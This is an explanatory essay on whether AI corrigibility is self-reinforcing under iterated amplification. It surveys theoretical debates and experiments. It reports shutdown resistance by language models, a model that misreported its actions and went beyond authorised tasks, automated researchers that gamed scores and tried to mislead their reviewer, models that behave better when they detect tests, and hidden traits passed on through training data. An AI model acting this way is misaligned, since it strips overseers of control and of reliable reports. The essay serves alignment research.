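Thinking might lead even an agent that sincerely wants correction to stop wanting it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem in an exchange with Shah, where he compared corrigibility with prediction. When a network trains on prediction, each wrong answer changes it in a way that makes the error less likely, so there is good reason to expect its predictions to improve, however many parameters it has. Developers could train for corrigibility in the same way if they could measure it perfectly, but they can't, because a corrigible agent and a deceptive one can take the same actions and get the same score.

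Byrnes concluded that the basin argument relies on the agent monitoring itself. The agent has to understand what corrigibility is, want it, and know enough about its own workings to stay corrigible while it learns. A change in the agent could escape this monitoring, make it less effective, weaken the agent's desire for corrigibility, or distort its idea of corrigibility. Byrnes thought that the more ways an agent can drift, the less likely it is to catch and reverse every change.

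Shah replied that a claim can cover endless cases and still be certain. Proving that 1 + 1 = 2 also proves that 1 + 1 isn't 3, isn't 4, and so on. Similarly, a single fact about the agent, that it notices drift and doesn't want it, might explain why it would correct every kind of drift.

A commenter then separated two claims:

- A fully corrigible agent will stay corrigible, because it notices and corrects its own drift.
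- A partly corrigible agent will become fully corrigible, because it knows that people want it to.

The commenter found the second claim less plausible, because it implies that an agent with a slightly wrong definition of corrigibility would not get stuck near true corrigibility without reaching it. Shah thought that counting the ways to go wrong could not refute the claim, since an intelligent agent chooses how to change itself. Similarly, most of the things a person could do to the glasses in their house would break them, but the glasses mostly survive because the person chooses what to do with them. Shah agreed that it was much less obvious how accurate the first definition has to be.

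Byrnes rejected even the first claim, using the example of a corrigible AI that serves a supervisor, S. The AI studies psychology and realises how much S loves her best friend, B. It then reads a philosophical argument that when S empathises with B, there is a small copy of B in S's mind. Since the AI tends to adopt S's attitudes, it starts to care about B too. It later wonders what would happen if S tried to hurt B, finds the thought horrifying, and decides that it would disobey S in that one unlikely case. It is then no longer corrigible, though nobody changed its training and it never set out to change its goals.

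Byrnes admitted this was a made-up, anthropomorphic story, but said the argument for the basin seemed to be one too. Shah accepted that goals could drift in this way but didn't see why it was a special problem for corrigibility. For example, an AI trained to make money might decide it would work better if it enjoyed its work, modify itself to enjoy it, and end up working constantly for no pay. Byrnes agreed that the problem was general, but he had raised it because he thought people were relying on the basin to solve it.

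Shah's claim is narrower than Byrnes had assumed. Shah assumes that the agent is already intelligent enough to keep its goals stable, and treats failure to do so as a lack of ability. If a toddler were surrounded by buttons that scrambled its brain, nobody could make it behave sensibly, but an adult who knew what the buttons did would avoid them. Shah thinks that an agent like the adult, given a definition of corrigibility that is 95 per cent right, would help people get it to 100 per cent.

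Byrnes replied that the order matters, because an agent might become intelligent enough to be dangerous before it is intelligent enough to keep its goals stable. This is a difficulty for iterated amplification, which deliberately starts from a weak agent. A weak agent may be more like the toddler, and it will think many new thoughts as it grows. H can reverse drift while the agents are weak, so the dangerous period would be between the round in which drift first becomes hard to reverse and the round in which agents can reliably prevent it.

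Byrnes also questioned what "95 per cent" corrigible could mean. Suppose an agent wants to do whatever its supervisor wants, except that it refuses to cause the extinction of Amazonian frogs. The exception will almost never matter, so the agent looks more than 99.9 per cent corrigible. But it will resist any attempt to remove the exception, and Byrnes suggested that it might be better to call the agent 0 per cent corrigible. In the toy model, this agent would have an error of 0.001 and still be outside the basin. Nobody can say how wide the basin is without a measure of error that accounts for which errors the agent would defend, and Byrnes thought finding a suitable definition would be extremely useful.

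He suggested that developers could keep an unchanging monitor to veto harmful changes, so that protection wouldn't depend on the changing agent's judgement, much as he might occasionally wake a stored copy of his 2020 self to inspect what his later self was doing. In iterated amplification, developers could keep earlier agents for this purpose, although an earlier agent might not understand its much more capable successor's thinking.

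### Corrigibility as the only goal

Both the frog lover and the AI that cares about B have a second goal that competes with corrigibility. In 2024, Harms proposed that developers try to prevent this by training an agent whose only ultimate goal is to be corrigible to a particular person or group, which he calls the principal.

Harms pictures possible goals as a landscape and training as throwing a marble onto it. Most of the landscape is flat, so the marble stays where it lands. For example, an agent that cares 60 per cent about paperclips and 40 per cent about staples will keep both goals, even if it makes only paperclips for now. The ground slopes only where an agent wants to have different goals. An agent that mostly wants to be a pure paperclip maker, and partly wants to be a pure staple maker, will soon turn itself into a pure paperclip maker. Harms thinks the ground also slopes toward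 corrigibility, because a largely corrigible agent will let its principal make it more corrigible.

He expects that an agent with slightly wrong values would not drift toward human values. People with unusual preferences don't usually try to get rid of them, and often defend them even when this disadvantages them. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* treats the existence of such a basin as an open question and asks how anyone could find out. If the basin did exist, an agent with slightly wrong values might also correct itself, and the basin argument would no longer favour corrigibility over other approaches.

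Harms disagrees with Christiano about where corrigibility should come from. Christiano's act-based agent lets H correct it because H prefers this. Harms thinks corrigibility that depends on another goal in this way won't be robust. Suppose the agent gives happiness slightly too much weight in its idea of what people prefer. If it reveals the flaw, people will fix it, which by the agent's flawed standard will leave future people worse off. The agent then has reasons both to reveal the flaw and to keep quiet about it, and Harms sees no guarantee that it will reveal it.

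An agent with no other goal avoids this conflict, but it also has no morals. Harms thinks that if its principal ordered a biological weapon, the agent should check repeatedly that the principal understood the consequences, and then build the weapon. So he considers the plan hopeless without a wise and trustworthy principal.

Corrigibility could also fail if the agent misidentifies its principal. Harms considers an agent that is meant to serve Alice but believes its principal is a future, more thoughtful Alice. It might resist shutdown to serve that future Alice. He guesses, with little confidence, that a long conversation with the present Alice would persuade the agent that something had gone wrong. An act-based agent that serves H's preferences on reflection could make a similar mistake.

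Another force pushes agents away from corrigibility. Even a corrigible agent should take shelter from an electromagnetic pulse that would destroy its circuits. If it learns from such cases to protect itself from interference in general, it may start to treat its principal's corrections as interference too. This is how Harms understood Yudkowsky's objection, and it could mean that corrigibility is at the top of a hill rather than in a basin. Harms didn't know which force would be stronger, and suspected that the picture of a landscape was too simple. He argued that the basin only has to be wide in the directions in which training usually errs.

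Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, call the idea the "corrigibility attractor hypothesis". In one short paragraph, they suggest that an agent trained only to be corrigible might find that getting better at empowering its principal serves its goal, which would reinforce its corrigibility. They also propose experiments to test their wider approach. Researchers would train models with between 7 billion and more than 70 billion parameters, then check whether the models stay corrigible as they gain ability and operate for long periods, and whether they obey a new order from their principal that conflicts with an earlier one.

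The experiments would provide direct evidence about the numbers missing from the toy model. Researchers could deliberately train models to be not quite corrigible, then see whether the models helped to repair the defect or defended it. But in an interview with Wiblin recorded in October 2025, Harms said that essentially no empirical work had followed his proposal. He called his own plan "extremely dangerous" and thought it would be much wiser to slow down the development of more capable AI.

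### A goal that doesn't resist correction

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) starts with almost any goal and mathematically constructs a version of it that gives the agent no reason to avoid correction. This method does not rely on the agent drifting towards corrigibility. Hudson uses the narrow sense of corrigibility, in which a goal is corrigible if the agent's best actions would be the same whether or not people could change the goal.

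The construction first lets the agent refuse any correction, such as an order to stop, without giving anything up, so the agent has no reason to spend resources on a more elaborate defence. The agent then predicts how well each action would serve its original goal if it refused all corrections. Its immediate reward is this prediction, whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus if it accepts the correction.

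Suppose finishing a job is worth 10 units, unplugging the off switch subtracts 1, and H is about to tell the agent to stop. With a bonus of 0.1, the agent's options have the following values.

| What the agent does | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone and refuses to stop | 10 | 10 |
| Leaves the switch alone and agrees to stop | 0 | 10.1 |
| Unplugs the switch and would refuse to stop | 9 | 9 |
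| Unplugs the switch and would agree to stop | 9 | 9.1 |

The original goal favours refusing when H asks the agent to stop, while the transformed goal favours stopping and leaving the switch alone. The agent considers only the immediate reward, so leaving the job unfinished doesn't matter to it. When nobody corrects it, it still works as effectively as before because its predictions take long-term results into account.

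Earlier proposals of this kind could give an agent an incentive to deceive itself, for example by coming to expect an enormous reward if it continued working. Hudson avoids this by giving the reward after the agent chooses an action but before it carries it out, so any change to its beliefs comes too late to raise the reward.

Another version covers agents that build other agents. Each agent can refuse changes to any of its descendants, so a change goes ahead only if every agent in the line agrees. A penalty also ensures that an agent gains nothing by building one without the same property. Hudson proves that the resulting goal gives an agent no incentive to build incorrigible successors. In practice, developers would have to define what counts as building another agent, which Hudson acknowledges needs more research.

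Hudson tested the basic version in two small simulated worlds. In one, an agent had to cross a tile that sent it a legitimate shutdown order 90 per cent of the time, though it could press a button beforehand to disable the tile. Of 64 agents trained with the transformed goal, 57 accepted shutdown in one version of the world and 59 in another, about as many as would have received the order. None of the other four training methods got more than six agents to accept it.

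One of those methods made it impossible for agents to refuse the order. In the version where this was the only working shutdown tile, 51 of the 64 agents learned to press the button instead, which prevented the order they would have obeyed from ever coming. Christiano's broader kind of corrigibility is meant to exclude this behavior.

In the other world, agents collected fruit, and picking certain unripe fruit led to an order to change goals. Agents with the transformed goal picked fruit without trying to avoid or seek out the order, and accepted it when they received it. A large reward for accepting the order worked about as well as the transformed goal where fruit was plentiful, but less well where fruit was scarce.

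These results show that a network can learn such a goal in a very simple setting. Hudson hasn't yet tested the method on language models. An agent could still block a correction if doing so had no disadvantage for it, so developers would have to make sure that interference always has one.

The construction tolerates errors of any size in the agent's estimate of how well an action will turn out. The agent still prefers to accept correction, as long as it uses the same estimate for accepting and refusing. This is useful in a starting agent, which will misjudge many things. But the transformed goal doesn't make the agent look for its own mistakes or want a better successor, so people have to notice the mistakes and supply the corrections. The proofs also apply only to agents that have exactly the transformed goal, and don't show that an agent with a slightly different goal would move towards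 it.

### Who does the correcting

In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), Jeremy Gillen argues that the basin is essentially an abstract description of ordinary engineering, in which engineers test a design, find problems, work out their causes and design fixes. They need the AI to be corrigible because otherwise it would have reasons to interfere.

If the agent only has to avoid interfering with correction, errors shrink no faster than people can find and understand them. The halving in the toy model would then depend on the engineers, and it would slow down as the agents became harder to understand. Christiano argues for a stronger effect, in which the agent itself helps look for errors and improve its successors.

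A reader who had been somewhat optimistic about the basin wrote that Gillen's post had a point and that "there really isn't much of a basin." The reader still thought that a roughly human-level AI could help a lot while it believed it was aligned, or behaved as if it were, but expected the help to end once the AI realised it wasn't aligned.

Another commenter defended the basin by arguing that an imperfectly corrigible agent would be cautious. Such an agent might work out that it could serve people better with more resources or greater intelligence. But even with an imperfect idea of corrigibility, it would know that a corrigible agent doesn't pursue such things, so it would leave them alone. This caution gives the agent a reason not to become less corrigible, but it doesn't clearly give it a reason to become more so, since it might also stop the agent from making large improvements to itself.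 The agent would then stay roughly as corrigible as it was until people corrected it, which is close to the process Gillen describes.

Harms has since become more doubtful about his own picture. On one view, an agent in the basin is already close to true corrigibility and can reach it through many small improvements. On another, a truly corrigible agent might need such a different design that developers would have to build an almost entirely new mind. Harms isn't at all confident that small changes would be enough. He had imagined developers making deliberate and sometimes large changes, and he thinks a large change has a big chance of knocking an agent out of the basin.

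It is hard to say how much one round of iterated amplification would change an agent. Each round is meant to add only a little ability, but distillation may train a new network, and two networks can give nearly the same answers while working very differently inside. Developers would have to know that the new agent wants correction for the same reasons as the old one, which they can't infer from similar answers.

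## What language models show about the starting agent

In 2018 Yudkowsky and Christiano were arguing about agents that nobody had built. Developers who tried iterated amplification now would probably start from a language model that was pretrained to predict the next token in a vast amount of text, then trained further to act as an assistant. Such a model combines two of the starting agents proposed in 2018. It learns from what people have written, as an imitation of a person would, and it gets most of its ability from text, as Zhu's restricted question-answerer would. Researchers can therefore test some premises of the 2018 debate on the kind of agent that developers would probably use.

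### Whether imitating people took a superintelligence

Yudkowsky's May argument needs every trustworthy imitation of a person, even an ordinary one, to be too hard for a harmless AI to learn.

In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (June 2022), Soares complained about people who were reassured that GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, could give answers that people call "aligned" to simple questions about ethics. Soares wrote that MIRI had expected this and had never thought this was the difficult part.

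Christiano replied under the post that he partly agreed, but that MIRI's record was worse than Soares made it sound. He quoted Yudkowsky's remark about how hard it would be to copy a decent person and wrote that progress in language modelling "makes this view look much worse than it did in 2018." He now expected developers to get inexact imitations that did useful work and broadly agreed with people about what one ought to do. He thought these qualities would probably survive when many imitations worked together, though he called this unclear. He also found it quite plausible that all this would happen before any system was intelligent enough to imitate people only as a means to some other end. He thought the X-and-only-X problem would become a giant concern once a system was that intelligent.

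Christiano's other example came from an older argument of Yudkowsky's, in which two plans would rescue a grandmother from a burning house, but one would destroy her music collection. Yudkowsky had doubted that an AI weak enough to be safe would know that this side effect was worth mentioning. Christiano thought GPT-3 already knew enough about what people care about to identify it. Soares accepted this, but had read the example as a point about how hard it is to specify exactly what you want. His concession helps the case for Christiano's act-based agents, because they need only a rough model of what H would object to.

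Soares answered on the main point that Yudkowsky's view didn't look much worse "yet". He thought some intellectual tasks were so demanding that only a dangerous system could do them, and that success with easier tasks was weak evidence about those. He doubted that an AI could find a subtle bug in a large program before it was close to doing the core work of a programmer. Good behaviour in a weak system also gave him little confidence in its successors. Similarly, chimpanzees have children, but a more intelligent descendant might not care about having as many as possible.

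They also disagreed about how much each new model should change anyone's mind. Christiano argued that if MIRI expected powerful AI to differ from language models in some way, each advance in language models had to count against MIRI's view. Soares agreed that each one did, but he thought only slightly. If Christiano's view gives each of the next ten advances a probability of 0.9 and Soares's view gives each one 0.85, seeing all ten would shift the odds toward Christiano's view by a factor of only about 1.8. If Soares's view gives each one 0.7 instead, the factor is about 12. Neither had written down such probabilities beforehand, so they couldn't settle how far the evidence should have moved them.

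Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, restated his premise about difficulty in terms of language models. He argued that a model's intelligence isn't limited to that of the people whose text it learns from. For example, a web page might list products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The page's author only has to choose 53 and 61 and multiply them to get 3,233. To predict "53" after "3,233", a model must factor the number, which is harder. With primes of several hundred digits, factoring the product is far beyond anyone's ability.

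Ordinary text raises the same difficulty. An author may spend days on a paragraph that the model has to predict one word at a time, with a small fixed amount of computation for each word. A perfect predictor would also have to predict the mistakes that people make without trying. Yudkowsky concluded that the training task is harder than being a human, and that a network that learned it would probably not think as humans do. He compared such a predictor to an actress, who can play a character without being like them. A model that talks like a decent person might therefore have nothing resembling that person's motives.

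Christiano agreed that these models are predictors and would become much smarter than people with enough training. But he asked whether a model's most useful thinking is the internal work of predicting what a person would say, or the human reasoning it predicts. One could test this by asking a model to forecast the end of a news story directly, and then asking it to predict how a person would reason about the story step by step. If the second method gives better forecasts, the model gets part of its ability from copying human reasoning. Christiano thought each method was better in some respects. He expected copying human reasoning to be more useful for most economically important work, and he expected AI to transform the world well before any model reached the limit Yudkowsky described.

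He also thought the difficulty of doing a task perfectly means little when nobody is close to a perfect score. In his example, a player of rock paper scissors sees the opponent's next move, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the code, which may be harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. A player who ignores the encrypted message still wins a third of the games, without needing to be especially intelligent. Jan Kulveit, another commenter, made a similar point about people. Human brains also try to predict their sensory input, and doing so perfectly would require understanding everything in the observable universe, but this doesn't show what a brain with limited resources learns.

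The exchange doesn't refute Yudkowsky's second premise as it applies to exact imitation, but Christiano had never relied on exact imitation. Language models are strong evidence that developers can use inexact imitation to get something useful and fairly humanlike without first building a superintelligence. They are weaker evidence that the result can be trusted. As a commenter on Christiano's 2022 reply observed, people say that lying is wrong and also lie, and a model that imitates people well will do both.

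### Whether trained models accept correction

Christiano's reply depends on a starting agent that is at least approximately corrigible. The easiest part of corrigibility to test is the narrow property from 2015, whether a system lets people switch it off.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a test by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models worked through a series of questions, using a command to request each new one. Partway through, the researchers told the models that using the command again would run a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later questions. The researchers concluded that some leading systems may resist shutdown in some situations, and that developers may find this hard to eliminate.

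*Revisiting the shutdown problem* distinguishes the claim that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations from the much stronger claim that, without substantial intervention, some future systems will resist when resisting would lead to an existential catastrophe. The first claim doesn't establish the second, and most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

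For a starting agent, why a model resists shutdown matters as much as how often it does. A model that avoids the shutdown script might be protecting itself, and further training on such cases might teach it to hide that aim. Or it might have learned to finish whatever it begins, and take the questions to be its more important instruction. Christiano would call this a benign failure, which the same training might correct. Both models would keep answering questions in this test, so we can't distinguish them by the rate of resistance alone.

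A more recent case concerns the broader kind of corrigibility. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October and had designed to do more complex work with less human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests showed more deceptive behaviour in Astra than in its predecessor. In some tests Astra didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks that people had authorised without checking back.

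These are close to Christiano's two requirements for a corrigible agent, that it keep its overseer informed and in control. Astra appears to have become worse at both as it became better at its work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model sometimes used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. It had also improved at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles.

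Training could create this trade-off. Suppose a grader gives a booking agent 1 point for each finished trip and nothing for a trip on which it stops to ask H a question. An agent that asks about one trip in five averages 0.8 points per trip, and one that never asks averages 1. Gradient descent will then favour the agent that never asks, even though nobody wanted to train it to ignore H. It is not known whether anything like this happened to Astra, and OpenAI said it would investigate the cause of the decline.

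Yudkowsky told Shah that he expected an agent's skill to carry over to new situations and its corrigibility to fail, and Astra fits that pattern. It also fits Shah's less alarming view that a network won't stay corrigible if its training gives it no incentive to. The case gives Christiano some support too, because OpenAI found the problem in testing and could still withhold the model. But OpenAI could find it only because Astra's reports visibly didn't match its actions. An agent waiting for a better opportunity would have made sure they matched.

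There is little public evidence. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but does not identify them. The press accounts draw on one report in the *Wall Street Journal* and give no failure rates, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how often Astra misreported its actions.

Researchers disagree about whether models like these are already good enough to start from. In an online discussion of GPT-5, one commenter framed the question as an induction like Christiano's. The commenter assumed that present methods would soon lead to human-level AI without further breakthroughs, and called this a huge assumption. If it held, the commenter thought, current models were already aligned enough to be the base case, or nearly so. They sometimes lied or flattered, but the commenter thought it very unlikely that GPT-5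 was already pretending to be aligned so that it could sabotage alignment research later.

Others replied that good behaviour was getting harder to interpret. One commenter thought Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 only seemed better aligned than an earlier version, mostly because it was more aware of its context and Anthropic had trained it hard not to do obviously bad things when writing code. The commenter added that the model often detected tests and behaved especially well during them. Amplification is meant to give models more options, but another commenter argued that current models behave acceptably because they have few options except doing roughly what their users ask.

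### Models that help to correct other models

In Christiano's account, a corrigible agent helps people build a better successor. Yudkowsky argued in July that only a very intelligent agent could help much with this. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how much current models can help by having Claude Opus 4.8, a more recent Anthropic model, research ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in smaller models.

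| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request because of the way somebody has disguised it |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is working on |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain a needless advantage |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it privately knows to be false |
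| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets somebody's demographic group determine what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five copies of Opus worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a method, implemented it, and trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate system then scored the result, and the copies shared what they had learned. The copies could not train the target on their own answers or on those of a larger model, so their methods had to work without giving the target a better-behaved model to copy. About three quarters of the methods used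 text the target had generated.

The score measured the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. Raising a model from 0.6 to 0.7 on a test with a maximum of 1 achieves (0.7 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6), or 25 per cent, of the possible improvement. Each failure had three to five tests, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean. A method that achieved 40, 40 and 10 per cent on three tests would score about 25 per cent, and one that left any test unimproved would score zero, so an agent could not do well by fixing only the easiest test. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

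The highest-ranked method for each of the ten failures also improved the target model on a further test the agents never saw. Methods chosen with the help of that test kept their benefit on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced misbehaviour in almost all of the longer simulated conversations used as a final check.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each and contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest because it favours the agents: the people had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. New groups of agents that were given human ideas as a starting point did no better than groups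 that chose their own direction.

Another experiment resembles a step of the induction. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet was slightly weaker, scoring 156 on an index of general capability against 158 for Opus. Sonnet could only create training data, and Opus was then trained on it by gradient descent. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples and gave the early version an alignment score of 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version of Opus that Anthropic released.

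This is evidence against the strong form of Yudkowsky's July premise, because a model that is not superintelligent, and is slightly weaker than its successor, helped make that successor behave better. It also supports Christiano's picture, in which the earlier agent supplies examples and judgements but doesn't have to invent a new mind. However, Yudkowsky's comparison was with a person of IQ 100 building an aligned person of IQ 140, and two points on the index is a very small gap. The early version of Opus had also already been trained on some alignment-relevant data, so Sonnet didn't start with an arbitrary network.

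The agents also had an outside standard, because people had decided in advance what counted as deception or sycophancy and built ways to measure it. Yudkowsky had complained that amplification lacks anything like the rules of Go, and these experiments had an equivalent for ten known failures. They don't show what would happen with a failure nobody has a test for. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures first among the ways the approach could break down.

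Checks of all 1,601 methods produced by the automated researchers found cheating in 39, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten it built training data that imitated the test, and in eight it tried to mislead the program that approved its plans (some cases involved more than one kind of cheating). None of the 39 methods was among the reported results. But at that rate, a series of 50 methods has about a 70 per cent chance of including at least one that involves cheating, if the attempts are independent.

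A corrigible agent isn't supposed to disguise a forbidden plan from its reviewer, even occasionally. The reviewer was another copy of Opus 4.8, so it may have shared the blind spots of the agents it checked. Chen and colleagues also say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could manipulate the evaluations. The 2.4 per cent figure therefore covers only cheating that a similar model could recognise.

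### When an agent can take over alignment work

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, consider a chain of agents much like Christiano's. Each agent helps people find a way to align the next one, and to judge whether they have succeeded. They list three ways in which the plan can fail:

- The developers wrongly judge the first agent to be safe, and it sabotages the research.
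- People and agents together can't find a way to align the next agent, and they know that they have failed.
- The research looks convincing but contains serious errors that nobody notices, so the developers wrongly believe that the next agent is aligned.

The first failure requires a treacherous starting agent, the case Yudkowsky and Zhu feared. The second is frustrating but leaves the developers free to stop. Bowkis and colleagues concentrate on the third because it can happen even when every agent in the chain is honest. Some important parts of alignment research have no clear measure of success, and people find the results hard to judge. An agent can make the same kind of mistake throughout its work without people or other agents catching it.

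Suppose an honest starting agent writes a test for whether its successor accepts correction, but the test detects only open refusals. The successor never refuses openly, but it sometimes leaves things out of its reports. It passes, H reads a well-argued account of the result, and both H and the starting agent believe the successor is safe. The starting agent was fully corrigible and would have fixed the test if anyone had noticed the flaw.

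This means the starting agent needs more than corrigibility. To be fit for alignment work, it must be willing to accept correction and able to do the work, and its likely mistakes must be ones that somebody can find. Chen and colleagues chose the work they automated partly because tests decide whether it has succeeded. That makes it a sensible place to begin, but a poor guide to the parts of alignment research where the third failure, mistakes that nobody can find, is likely.

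The agents might also find correction harder as the systems they correct become more capable. Chen and colleagues point out that a 30-minute training run gives quick feedback, while some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Alignment could then progress more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. In the toy model of the basin, each round would remove a smaller share of the old error but add as much new error as before.

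### Whether distillation passes on hidden flaws

A starting agent's flaws matter less if they disappear when developers train the next agent. But a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues suggested that some flaws can carry over even when the training data show no sign of them, an effect the researchers called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how subliminal learning works. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats, and then ask it to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then train a second model, the student, on the remaining answers, without showing it the instruction about cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes chooses the cat enthusiastically.

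A person reading the numbers would not have found any reference to cats. If a teacher could pass on an unwillingness to accept correction in the same way, H could check every answer the teacher gave and still train a successor that shared the flaw. The experiment therefore casts doubt on the distillation step of the induction. It also casts doubt on using the previous agent to prepare training data, because filtering out visibly bad examples might not be enough.

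In the original experiments, teacher and student shared a base model, the pretrained network both started from. Successive agents in iterated amplification would often share one too, because the cheapest way to produce A[n+1] is to train a copy of A[n] or of the model A[n] came from. Developers could avoid this by starting each round from a different network, but then they would know even less about whether the new agent wanted correction for the same reasons as the old one.

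Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile, at least in the open models they studied. It depended on LoRA, a technique that leaves a network's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, ordinary training can change all one million numbers. LoRA with a "rank" of 8 trains two smaller tables, of 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000, and adds their product to the original, so it adjusts only 16,000 numbers. A higher rank allows a more complicated change.

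The researchers trained the language model Qwen on 10,000 examples for each experiment and counted how often its answers named the teacher's animal. For wolves, the figure was 8.9 per cent before training, about 21 per cent at rank 8, 50 per cent at rank 32 and 10 per cent at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Their explanation is that a small addition can't reproduce the teacher's choice of digits by itself, so at some ranks it makes a broader change to the model that also transfers the preference.

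The effect also depended on the system prompt. One group of students trained on the numbers with a prompt that called them ChatGPT. At rank 8, they named wolves in 97.9 per cent of answers with that prompt, but in only 0.9 per cent when the prompt called them Qwen.

These results are mostly reassuring for someone choosing a starting agent. Developers can train all the weights, and they may be able to remove the signal in other ways. In an earlier study, Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal to the places in the data where teacher and student would have predicted different tokens, and the effect vanished when they left those places out of training. Nobody in these experiments tried to transmit a disposition to resist correction, which is also a much more complex trait than a liking for wolves.

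The dependence on context is less reassuring. If H had tested the last group of students only under the instruction that called them Qwen, H would have found no unusual interest in wolves and might have declared them free of the flaw. Auditors could likewise miss a successor's hidden disposition if it appeared only in conversations resembling its training. Cloud and colleagues also found subliminal learning reliably in several of OpenAI's models. The LoRA explanation may not hold for those, because OpenAI doesn't disclose the methods its training service uses.

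### One round and many

Each of these experiments covers at most one step of the process. In the subliminal learning studies, one teacher trains one generation of students. The automated researchers try hundreds of methods, but every method starts from the same target model, so neither improvements nor flaws accumulate. Sonnet 5 helped correct an early version of Opus 4.8, and the experiment ended before the corrected model had helped train another model. The 2018 puzzle experiment did repeat amplification and distillation many times, but it began with a random network and measured only whether the answers were right.

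A direct test of Christiano's claim would start with a language model that has a known defect, such as a tendency to leave failures out of its reports. The model would help train a slightly more capable successor, which would help train the next, and so on for perhaps ten rounds. Researchers would measure the defect after each round and record whether each model helped remove it or protected it. Potham and Harms's proposed experiments on corrigible models would cover part of this test.

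Such a test would also have to include the training that makes each new agent more capable. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether their improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, as they would have to in every later round of iterated amplification. The decline that OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra is a reason to doubt that the improvements would last without repeated correction.
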